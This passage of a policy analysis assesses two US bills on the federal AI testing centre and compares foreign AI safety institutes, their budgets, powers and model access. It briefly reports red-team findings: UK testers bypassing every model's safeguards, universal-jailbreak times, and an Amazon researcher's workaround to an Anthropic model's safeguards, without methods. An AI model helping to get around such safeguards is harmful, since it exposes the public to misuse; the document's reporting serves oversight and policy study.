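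Whichever account is right, H.R. 9363 would not have saved Burns's job. The bill requires a director with suitable experience, which he had, but sets no term and does not limit the reasons for removal. An official appointed by a department head normally serves as long as the department head wishes. S. 3952 does not create the post.

Chris Fall replaced Burns and served until July, when the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that reporting indicated the White House had ousted Fall as well. But Khanna also says in the same letter that Fall resigned, so the claim that he was forced out needs better evidence.

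The centre still had no permanent director in November. The three-month deadline in H.R. 9363 would not have helped, because it applies only to the first appointment after enactment. The federal law on vacancies would not have helped either, because its time limits cover only posts that need Senate confirmation. NIST's director could therefore remain the centre's acting head indefinitely. A deadline for filling each vacancy would be a small addition to the bill and easier to defend in court than protection from removal.

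### The missing page and the missing reports

Transformer reports that the Commerce Department took down its page on the May 2026 testing agreements without explanation. Neither bill would have required it to keep the page up or to publish a list of the developers the centre works with.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who told the centre to pause public reports while they put the order into effect. Internal testing would continue. Officials were growing more worried that advanced models could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and some test results on those risks should be classified. But the centre still published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, and NIST lists the October guidance on AI incidents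 among its recent releases. Yet in November ABC News carried AP's report that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Officials probably allowed exceptions to the pause, at least for Chinese models and general guidance.

Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House on 26 June to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He supported the National Security Agency's role in testing, but argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and has alerted businesses to security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Khanna asked Lutnick in August to justify the halt, and complained that the centre's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship.

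President Trump's AI Action Plan had already told the centre to publish such findings "as appropriate", in the passage Khanna quotes. H.R. 9363 would let the director publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". The bill would make clear that the decision is the director's, but a White House that disagreed could have the Commerce secretary replace the director.

Congress could instead require the centre to publish its results for every model already on the market, and to send dangerous details to Congress in a classified annex. Budd and Khanna could then have cited a legal duty that the White House could not have removed by replacing the director.

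### A seat at the table

H.R. 9363 has firmer requirements on meetings than on publication. As introduced, the bill requires the White House to include the centre's director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy. This requirement could have mattered in July, when the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of cybersecurity flaws across agencies. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the participants included the Commerce and Homeland Security departments but not the centre. Even under the bill, officials might have argued that handling reports of software flaws is operational work and not AI policy, or that Commerce already represented the centre.

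Taking part in discussions would not have guaranteed the centre influence. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials in June, when the centre appeared to have little say over the restrictions on the company's models.

In November two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry, while others expect that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both bills would keep the centre in NIST, but neither would stop its staff from taking requests from the White House. The table shows what each bill would probably have changed.

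| Event | S. 3952 | H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff losses, early 2025 | Nothing; no minimum staff | Little; the secretary would report gaps to Congress |
| Renamings, June 2025 and autumn 2026 | Legal name would stay the same | Legal name would stay the same |
| Removal of Burns, April 2026 | Nothing; no post of director | Nothing; no term or protection from removal |
| Deletion of the agreements page, May 2026 | Nothing; no duty to publish agreements | Nothing; no duty to publish agreements |
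| Halt to assessments, June 2026 | Nothing; no duty to publish results | Little; the director would decide, but could lose the job |
| Exclusion from Gold Eagle, July 2026 | Nothing; no right to take part | Possibly a seat, if the initiative counts as AI policy |
| No permanent director since July 2026 | Nothing; no post of director | Nothing; the deadline covers only the first appointment |
| Informal reporting to the White House, autumn 2026 | Little; the centre would stay in NIST | Little; the centre would stay in NIST |

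On this record, S. 3952 would have changed little except the centre's name, while H.R. 9363 would have given it slightly more standing inside government. The case for either bill rests on the risk that the centre will be closed, which has not happened yet. Transformer wrote in July that the centre "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined", and the bills would do much more to prevent closure than neglect.

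### Ten, twenty or a hundred million dollars

The bills and drafts differ widely on money.

| Source of money | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | One year | Law |
| Technology Modernization Fund | $10 million | Two years | Loan |
| S. 3952, Title I | No figure | — | In committee |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | House committee approval |
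| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2029 | Discussion draft |

The loan brings the centre's funding to about $15 million this year, according to Transformer. Even if appropriators provided the full amount H.R. 9363 would authorize, the centre would have only a third more than it has now. If they kept the appropriation at $10 million, the centre would lose a third of its current funding once the loan ran out. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could continue much as it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

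Obernolte thinks $20 million is too little. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he put the need at close to $100 million a year and that Kratsios agreed the centre could use more. Obernolte's June draft with Trahan would authorize $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop. H.R. 9363 would authorize a total of $120 million over six years.

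At the House markup, Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the centre's authorization from $20 million to $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call. He said he did not yet know exactly how much the centre would need. Two people familiar with the discussions gave Transformer a different reason: a procedural rule stops bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and the centre's ceiling was $20 million. Transformer also reports that officials stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them, which does not quite match Roll Call's account. The two explanations may both be true, but only the ceiling explains why the bill authorized exactly $20 million.

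In April 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) urged Congress to increase funding for NIST and the centre, calling it "imperative". In November, five weeks into fiscal 2027, AP still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year. If Congress extends last year's funding without passing new spending bills, the centre's funding will normally stay near last year's level, even if H.R. 9363 becomes law in the meantime.

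The wording of an appropriation can matter as much as the amount. "Up to $10 million" is a ceiling, so Commerce may spend less. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that courts could not review the Indian Health Service's decision to end a programme for disabled children, because Congress had funded the agency with a lump sum without setting money aside for the programme in law. A secretary who wanted to shrink the centre could rely on the same principle. The fiscal 2026 package set a minimum for NIST's existing AI measurement work. Using "not less than" for the centre too would protect its budget for that year better than a much larger authorization could.

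### Fifteen experts

H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce secretary hire up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the usual federal rules on appointments and pay. Their basic pay could reach the vice president's official salary rate, about $290,000 a year, compared with a little under $200,000 at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. S. 3952 would also help with hiring, but its 15 extra places would be for the whole of NIST.

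Frontier developers can still pay much more. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI advertised research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, plus shares. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average stock-based pay that year at about $1.5 million per employee. Federal conflict-of-interest law widens the gap for people who already work at these companies, because officials generally cannot take part in decisions that affect a company whose shares they own. A researcher with Anthropic shares would have to sell them, stay out of work on Anthropic or get a waiver.

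The centre has attracted strong researchers anyway. Some want access to classified information or to models from several developers at once, and others care about public service. Getting an offer in weeks instead of months may matter more to them than a higher salary, and the special hiring power would also speed up offers. But a director was removed within days, apparently because of his previous employer. That is likely to put off the same researchers, and the hiring clause does not address such removals.

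Fifteen people at the top rate would cost about $4.4 million a year in basic pay, or about 44% of a $10 million budget and 22% of a $20 million one. Benefits, computing power and everyone else's salaries would be extra. The centre could use the hiring power fully only if Congress also provided more money.

The introduced text also has a drafting problem. It limits the secretary to 15 appointments "under this subsection", but that subsection also contains the general power to appoint the centre's officers and employees. Read literally, the cap would apply to ordinary staff as well as the highly paid experts. A court would probably limit it to the experts, since the cap appears in the paragraph about them, and NIST could also hire under its existing powers. Changing "subsection" to "paragraph" would remove the doubt. Roll Call reports that Obernolte offered an amendment to eliminate the cap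 on experts but withdrew it.

### Five years, and perhaps a move

The centre's legal basis under H.R. 9363 would end five years after enactment. Commerce could then keep the centre running under NIST's general AI powers, as it does now, but the centre would lose its statutory duties, its special hiring power and its director's right to join White House discussions.

Developers would also have reason to worry about the sunset, because the introduced bill exempts their material from public records requests but does not specify whether the exemption would continue after the section expires. A company deciding in the fourth year whether to hand over sensitive training records might wait to see whether Congress renews the law. Researchers considering a job at the centre would face similar uncertainty about their pay. Congress could address both problems by keeping the confidentiality and employment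 terms in force for anyone who relied on them before the sunset.

There is a reasonable case for an end date. Nobody can be confident that today's division between voluntary testing and regulation will suit the AI systems of 2031, and a deadline would force Congress to look at the centre's results. It may also win votes from members who dislike permanent new offices. But Congress often misses deadlines, and the centre could lose its legal basis simply because Congress ran out of time. The bill also authorizes money through fiscal 2032, which would run past the end date if the bill passed in December 2026. S. 3952 avoids these problems by giving the centre no end date, and Congress could still require a formal review after five years.

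The bill would let the Commerce secretary conduct a study on moving the centre out of NIST, "as the Secretary determines appropriate". Transformer describes the bill as calling for this study, but the text does not require it. The study could recommend moving the centre elsewhere within Commerce or giving it more powers or money. The secretary would have to send the study to the House and Senate committees within 30 days of finishing it.

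Some lawmakers have discussed a bigger move, to the departments of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer's sources. They worry that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with finding fault in a leading American product. The study as written would not have to consider those departments. The secretary would also be judging whether to give up part of his or her own department, so Congress would get a more independent answer by assigning the study to the Government Accountability Office.

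## How other countries set up and empower their institutes

Since late 2023, at least eight other governments, counting the European Union as one, have set up an office that does some of the US centre's work. Comparing them helps to separate whether a statute creates the institute from whether anyone can make a developer cooperate with it, since either can be true without the other.

Most of the staff figures below are estimates from the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), not official counts. The report gives the EU AI Office about 60 people, but the European Commission has put the whole office at more than 125, so the lower figure may cover only safety staff. The Canadian and Australian budgets are the sums their governments announced at launch, and Singapore's is the original funding of the university centre that took on the role. A dash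 marks a figure these sources do not give.

| Institute | Legal basis | Parent body | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | No statute of its own | NIST | About $15 million this year | About 60 |
| UK AI Security Institute | No statute | Science and technology department (2025) | Almost six times the US centre's | About 200 |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision; tasks under the AI Act | European Commission | — | 60 to 125 or more |
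| South Korea | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | State research institute under the science ministry | — | — |
| Japan | No statute | Government technology agency, IPA | — | About 30 |
| Canada | No statute | Innovation ministry | C$50 million over five years | — |
| Singapore | No statute | University research centre | S$50 million | — |
| India | No statute | Electronics and IT ministry | — | — |
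| Australia | No statute | Industry department | A$29.9 million | — |

| Institute | Access to models | Powers over developers | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | By agreement | None | Evaluations, draft guidance |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement, often before release | None | Evaluations, research on safeguards |
| EU AI Office | Can demand it | Information requests, evaluations, corrective measures, fines | Compliance talks, code of practice |
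| South Korea | — | None of its own; the minister investigates and fines | Risk research, test methods |
| Japan | By agreement | None | Guides, open-source test tool |
| Canada | — | None | Funded research |
| Singapore | Joint tests with other institutes | None | Test methods |
| India | — | None | Research through universities |
| Australia | — | None | Tests and advice for government |

Canada's institute mainly funds research, much of it through the research organization CIFAR. Singapore made an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute, and the centre has put much of its effort into shared test methods. India's institute is a hub that passes projects to universities. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) does not include India in its list of the international network's ten members. Australia announced its institute in November 2025 to advise ministers and regulators,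 who would continue to enforce existing law.

### Britain: influence without a statute

The British government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that it should test models itself because developers' own safety research followed no common standard and only a government could run tests that depend on secret national-security knowledge. It set up the institute without an act of Parliament, since British ministers can create a unit inside a department and fund it from the department's budget. On paper, a minister could therefore close the institute about as easily as a US commerce secretary could close the American one.

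In February 2025, ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, four months before Washington dropped "safety" from the US centre's name. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech and emphasised weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change". The institute also gained a criminal misuse team shared with the Home Office and closer ties with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

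The British institute has more resources than most of the others. In July 2026 Transformer reported that it had almost six times the funding of the US centre and more than three times the staff. If the comparison is with the $15 million the US centre has this year, the British budget is a little under $90 million, which is consistent with the £66 million a year that the institute has advertised.

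Developers let the UK institute test their models before release under voluntary agreements. In return, they learn roughly how long their defences would hold against skilled attackers, and they can repair them before anyone else tests them. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* describes the institute's first *Frontier AI Trends* report, from December 2025. The institute's testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, had risen from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models.

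The institute's influence inside government depends on people and working relationships. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser when Transformer reported this, and its interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. The institute gives its findings to regulators, who have legal powers it lacks.

None of this guarantees the institute access to new models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites September reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was finished. In a letter published that month, the institute disclosed that Anthropic had told it no organization outside the United States had access to the Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan,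 announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

How much access Britain had lost is uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states flatly that the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States, but The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss. Narayan said a country that relies on someone else's technology should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

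### Would a British statute help?

In November 2024 Kyle told a conference that a planned AI bill would make developers' testing agreements binding and put the institute at arm's length from ministers. The bill never appeared. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports no progress on such a bill under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, although Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for AI legislation.

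The most direct proposal since then is a public petition from May 2025, *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (Parallel Parliament, 2025). It asked for the institute to have legal authority to evaluate models before they are deployed in Britain, and for institute teams inside each regulator. The petition had 15 signatures when recorded, but its design is more interesting than that count suggests because it would put testers next to the officials who can act on a result, which is what Obernolte wants from his "regulatory toolbox".

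Other British proposals would not change the institute's status. A private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would ban AI systems able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Such bills rarely pass without government support. In October Narayan promised to look at incident reporting in a cybersecurity bill already before the House of Lords. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

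A statute confirming the institute's existence would not have changed what the September reports described. A statute making testing a condition of sale in Britain might have helped with models sold there, but it would have put an American company between the British and American governments, and the company could have responded by not releasing the model in Britain.

### The EU: a legal right to open the model

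The European Commission created its AI Office by a decision in January 2024, some months before the AI Act became law, so the office also began without a statute. The act then gave the Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and required it to do so through the office. The office's powers therefore legally belong to the Commission. National authorities oversee most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

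The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. Suppose the office suspects that a company has understated how much its new model helps with cyberattacks. It would normally start with a "technical compliance dialogue", which the European Commission calls its first tool of choice and has used with developers since 2025. If talking failed, it could go further:

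1. Under Article 91 it can request documents and information. A company that refuses, or sends incomplete or misleading answers, risks a fine.
2. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient, or if the act's panel of independent scientists issues a formal alert about a systemic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that it can appoint outside experts and ask for access through a programming interface or to the source code. Refusing this can also lead to a fine.
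3. It can require the company to reduce the risk and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. The Commission can impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the limit would be €1.2 billion. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million, so it mostly affects young companies with expensive models and few sales.

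The American and European arrangements differ most when a developer wants to withdraw halfway through a test. Under a voluntary American agreement, it can. In Europe, withdrawing would itself be an offence, and the office could use the information it had gathered to order a repair. H.R. 9363 would forbid American regulators to use a developer's information in this way.

The Next Web points out that the European powers apply to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. The act does not require developers to get approval before a launch, and a company that dislikes the terms can launch elsewhere first. Because the powers depend on a model being offered in the EU, a model that a company uses only for its own research, like the unreleased one involved in the Hugging Face breach, probably falls outside these rules. Models on the market before August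 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Four months is too short to judge whether these powers work. The Commission plays down the change, saying that in August the dialogues would continue and perhaps intensify. But the power to issue fines changes those dialogues, and developers may already be giving fuller answers. Outsiders cannot tell, because the talks are private. The office also needs specialists who can test a model, because source code is of little help without them. On the Japanese estimates, Britain's institute, which has no legal powers, has about three times as many people as the office.

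### South Korea: an institute in the statute book

South Korea is the only country in the tables whose parliament has written its institute into law. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act is headed "AI Safety Institute" in the English version published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). The government had opened the institute in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the act, so the law confirmed an existing body, as the American bills would.

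South Korea's AI act directs the minister of science and ICT to establish, designate or operate an institute that researches AI safety risks and works with counterparts abroad, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The ministry settles much of the rest, and a draft decree under the act covers how the institute is designated and run, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology opened consultation*. The law therefore recognizes the institute and leaves a minister in charge of it, which is close to what H.R. 9363 would do.

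Other articles set out the duties on developers, and the minister enforces them. According to Chambers and Partners' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, Article 32 requires operators of AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing to assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and handling safety incidents, and send the results to the minister. Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that the draft decree set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations and added that a system must meet criteria published by the ministry. The FRONTIER Act uses the same computing figure.

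South Korea's penalties are too small to matter much to a frontier developer. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, for offences such as ignoring the minister's order to stop or correct a violation. The act took effect on 22 January 2026 with a one-year grace period, according to APAA (2026), an association of Asian patent attorneys, so enforcement has barely begun.

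Korean officials called the safety duties for frontier AI a world first, and Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes the institute as overseeing assessments of safety and trust. But although the institute is established in law, what it may test remains unsettled. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that the National Assembly should amend Article 12 so that the institute can test systems already in use. American drafters face the same problem, because listing an institute's functions in law protects those functions but may make its other work harder to defend.

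### Japan: guidance first, penalties later

Japan set up its institute in February 2024 as a joint project of 12 ministries and agencies with five research and technology bodies. A council led by the Cabinet Office sets policy, and a secretariat inside IPA, a government technology agency, does the daily work. The institute's executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo.

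The institute has been productive for its size. It has written guides to evaluation and red-teaming, released an open-source test tool in September 2025, and published advice in January 2026 on responding to AI incidents. It also helps run the study group that updates the government's AI guidelines for business. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* stresses that the institute is not a regulator and does not issue fines or approvals.

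Japan's AI Act, in full force since September 2025, creates a strategic headquarters chaired by the prime minister, but its chapters on duties and basic measures do not mention the country's AI safety institute. Article 16 directs the government to study how people develop and use AI, analyse cases in which it has harmed people's rights, and offer guidance and advice. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI "must cooperate" with government measures, but the act has no penalties for those that don't.

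In its status report, the institute calls itself a "virtual organization" whose partners follow different rules on handling information, and says it has so many layers of governance that it struggles to respond quickly. Limits on civil service pay also make hiring hard. A statute could simplify this arrangement if it gave the institute its own staff and a single line of command instead of confirming the present structure.

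So far Japan's government has used plans and budgets to strengthen its institute. A cabinet plan of December 2025 called for roughly doubling the institute's staff, and the prime minister has spoken of reaching about 200, the size of the British institute. In July 2026 the cabinet revised the plan, partly in response to Anthropic's Mythos, according to a Jiji Press report in The Nation Thailand, *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) calls for the institute to evaluate frontier models for threats to national security, and for ministries to have a mechanism for acting on the results. Neither main American bill directly addresses the lack of such a mechanism.

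The plan also promised a review of the AI Act, and that review has moved quickly. On 18 November a Cabinet Office working group proposed that providers of high-performance AI that could be misused for cyberattacks or terrorism should take safety measures and report to the government. *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), from the news site 日本時事新聞, adds that foreign providers would be covered and that penalties would apply only to providers that failed to report or obey an order. On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill that would strengthen state authority and introduce penalties, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). These accounts describe new authority for the state but do not make clear what role the institute would play.

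### How much does the statute explain?

The British and American institutes are the most similar pair. Neither has a statute, both rely on voluntary agreements, and they have tested some of the same models. Yet OpenAI's and Anthropic's model cards in mid-2026 credited only the British institute with finding vulnerabilities. If that reflects a real gap in performance, the lack of a statute cannot explain it. The British institute has more money, more staff and better-connected leaders. It is impossible to tell from one pair which of these matters most, especially since a government that values an institute will tend to provide all three.

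This shows that an institute can do good work without a statute, but a statute could still help the US centre. The British institute has survived a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister, but each new government wanted to keep it. The American centre has lost two directors in a few months and had its public reports paused. A statute would help protect an institute from a government that didn't want to keep it, which the British institute has not yet faced.

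South Korea and the EU show that an institute's legal status is separate from its legal power. Korea's institute has a statutory basis, but the minister holds the powers. The EU's office was created by executive decision, yet it implements an act that carries large fines. The EU arrangement provides a way to test a model whose developer refuses, which the Korean institute's statutory basis does not. No country in the tables has tried quite what S. 3952 or H.R. 9363 proposes, a statutory institute in a country with no national safety duties on frontier developers, so their experience can't show how well it would work.

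Where the developers are based may matter as much as either. Britain and Japan depend on American companies and, if the September reports are right, on the American government's permission. The EU can use access to its market as leverage, at the risk of delayed launches. The United States is home to most of the leading developers, and its courts have jurisdiction over their offices, staff and computers. A legal power to compel developers would therefore be more useful to the American centre than to its British counterpart. This is also a reason for the United States to be cautious about copying Britain's voluntary model, since Britain largely lacks the option of a compulsory one.

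Nine institutes, none much more than three years old, are too few and too new to support a statistical conclusion. Only one has its own article in a national statute, which has been in force for less than a year, and only one can demand access to a model. The factors that lead governments to choose a legal form, such as how worried they are about AI, also affect how well their institutes perform. The cases can disprove a sweeping claim, but they can't show how much difference a statute makes.

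Changes within one country would be better evidence. If Japan passes its bill, researchers could compare what the same companies give the same institute before and after penalties exist. But the planned increase in the institute's staff would make the result harder to interpret, unless the law took effect well before the new staff started.

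## Who the centre would work with, at home and abroad

Classified tests require people and equipment that a measurement office lacks. The Energy Department and its laboratories hold much of the government's secret knowledge of nuclear weapons, so testers need their scientists to write the questions and mark the answers, and their secure computers to store the model's output. For tests involving cyberattacks, they need the National Security Agency (NSA), which studies how foreign governments break into networks. They also need Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which works with the companies that run power grids and water systems.

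### The testing taskforce

In November 2024 the institute formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Defense Department (including the NSA), Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The members were to develop test methods, carry out joint test attacks on models, and share equipment and specialists. Their subjects ranged from biological weapons to conventional military capabilities.

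The taskforce continued after the change of president and the centre's first renaming. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. But NIST does not identify the models the taskforce has tested, so outsiders cannot tell how much the agencies contribute. Neither main bill mentions the taskforce, so even if either passed, an agency could stop sending experts without breaking the law.

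The centre also works with agencies that have nothing to do with weapons. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) describes a March 2026 agreement with the General Services Administration, which runs a shared platform where federal agencies try out generative AI. The centre agreed to supply methods for testing these tools before and after an agency adopts them. S. 3952 would make this kind of help one of the centre's listed functions.

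Some critics fear that security agencies will crowd out this civilian work. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues that the administration is framing model safety as a national security matter, which overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He was commenting on the leadership of the Super Intelligence Force, but most of its founding members were also security agencies.

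### What the bills would ask of other agencies

Among the centre's possible partners, S. 3952 deals mainly with the Energy Department, which would run the testbeds jointly with NIST. Under a written agreement, NIST would have to pay for any computing power or expertise the department provided. If a laboratory charged $1 million for a test, that would use a tenth of a $10 million budget.

The bill lets "the Secretary" waive repayment but does not make clear which secretary it means. The testbed section uses the term for the energy secretary, but the waiver has to serve the Commerce Department's missions, which suggests the commerce secretary. On that reading, the Commerce Department could cancel its own debt, even though another clause forbids its officials to use the Energy Department's "monetary resources". Requiring both secretaries to agree would resolve the problem.

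Two other clauses could hinder joint testing. The bill's limit on who can see confidential material also covers the testbed programme, so it could prevent the Energy Department's scientists from seeing evidence in a programme their department helped to run. The commerce secretary would also have to ensure "no duplication" of work by Energy's researchers or by "relevant industries". Independent testers often need to repeat a developer's tests, as the centre did with two of Z.ai's. A court would probably not forbid such repeat tests, but Congress could avoid the question by banning only unnecessary duplication, as H.R. 9363 does for NIST's other AI work.

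H.R. 9363, as introduced, would require the director to consult the White House science office, the secretaries of energy, defence and homeland security, and members of the intelligence community. These largely match the partners the administration listed for the centre when it dropped "safety" from the name, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The National Institutes of Health, a founding member of the taskforce, would take part only if the director considered its parent department relevant.

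The bill would require the director to ask the Energy Department for its views, but it would not require the department to lend a scientist, open a secure laboratory or tell the director about its own tests. It also does not specify who would pay for such help. The Commerce secretary would have to include information about the consultations in the annual report to Congress, which might embarrass an agency that refused to cooperate.

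The bill would also give the director a place in the White House's AI policy processes and direct access to its science office and the National Security Council. S. 3952 has no equivalent provision.

### The decision on Mythos and Fable

The government's restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026 are a good test of how useful this access would be. Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced model, was available only to selected partners. Fable 5 was a version for the public with extra safeguards. The dates below come from Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* and Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, and most of what is known about the centre's role comes from Transformer.

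| Date, 2026 | Event | The centre's reported part |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signed the order on voluntary review of advanced models | — |
| Week of 8 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public | Apparently tested the technology days before the shutdown |
| 12 June | Commerce barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone | Little influence |
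| 15 June | Officials discussed the models with Anthropic | Chris Fall, the director, held technical meetings |
| 26 June | Commerce let some "trusted" US organizations use Mythos 5 | — |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls on both models | — |

A warning from Amazon led to the restrictions. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, recounts that an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable's safeguards and that the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials. Commerce's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, then sent Anthropic a letter. The restrictions covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone.

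The letter came from Commerce, but several people outside the department took part in the decision. Transformer, citing Politico, lists officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos: National Cyber Director Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, three White House aides, Lutnick and the head of the export control office, but nobody from NIST. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

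The centre could have helped to settle the main technical dispute. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the workaround "simple" and said other public models had similar ones. If that was right, withdrawing Fable would have done little to stop an attacker. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that at least one security researcher who had seen the work called it defensive research, not a jailbreak. It also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, a concern Anthropic said they had never raised with it. Comparing Fable with models already on sale would have addressed Anthropic's claim about other models, but not the dispute over Mythos.

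The centre may have made such a comparison. It published no findings on either model, and Transformer's judgement that the centre's evaluations mattered little rests on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting. The centre's part in lifting the restrictions is even less clear. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable, and the centre's staff were well placed to do some of that analysis. His terms for lifting the controls, quoted by Reuters, were that Anthropic would look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and future releases. The centre already had a voluntary agreement with Anthropic that covered some of the same activities.

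H.R. 9363 might have brought Fall into the talks sooner, but the White House could have described them as an export control case rather than an AI policy process. Lutnick did not need a statute to hear from the centre, because it was in his own department. In 2025 the administration had planned for the centre to work with the export control office.

The direct line to the National Security Council looks more useful. Fall could have sent the council a written assessment of whether the workaround gave attackers anything new, which would have made it harder for officials to claim later that nobody had told them. But they would have been free to ignore it, and a director who contradicted the commerce secretary in writing would have risked dismissal.

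The bill's ban on using a developer's information to regulate that developer might also have limited the government's use of test results. An export restriction is a form of regulation, so Anthropic could have argued that Commerce could not base one on tests of a model Anthropic had supplied. The centre could have repeated its tests on the public version of Fable, but Mythos had no public version. The government might then have been unable to use some of its own best evidence, though it could still have acted on a tip from Amazon.

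Anthropic wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts" for blocking dangerous models, according to Gulf News. It did not object to the government having that power. Neither voluntary bill would create such a process. The bills could improve the centre's evidence, but Commerce could still use its export powers without relying on it.

### The network of institutes

The centre's foreign partners can supply expertise too. Governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. Its members, nine countries and the European Union, first met in San Francisco that November. They planned to share research, develop common ways of testing models and help countries with less technical capacity take part. The United States was the first chair.

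In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They dropped "safety" from the name, as the American and British institutes had done, and focused more narrowly on how to test models. Britain became the network's coordinator.

Its first three joint exercises were mostly about methods:

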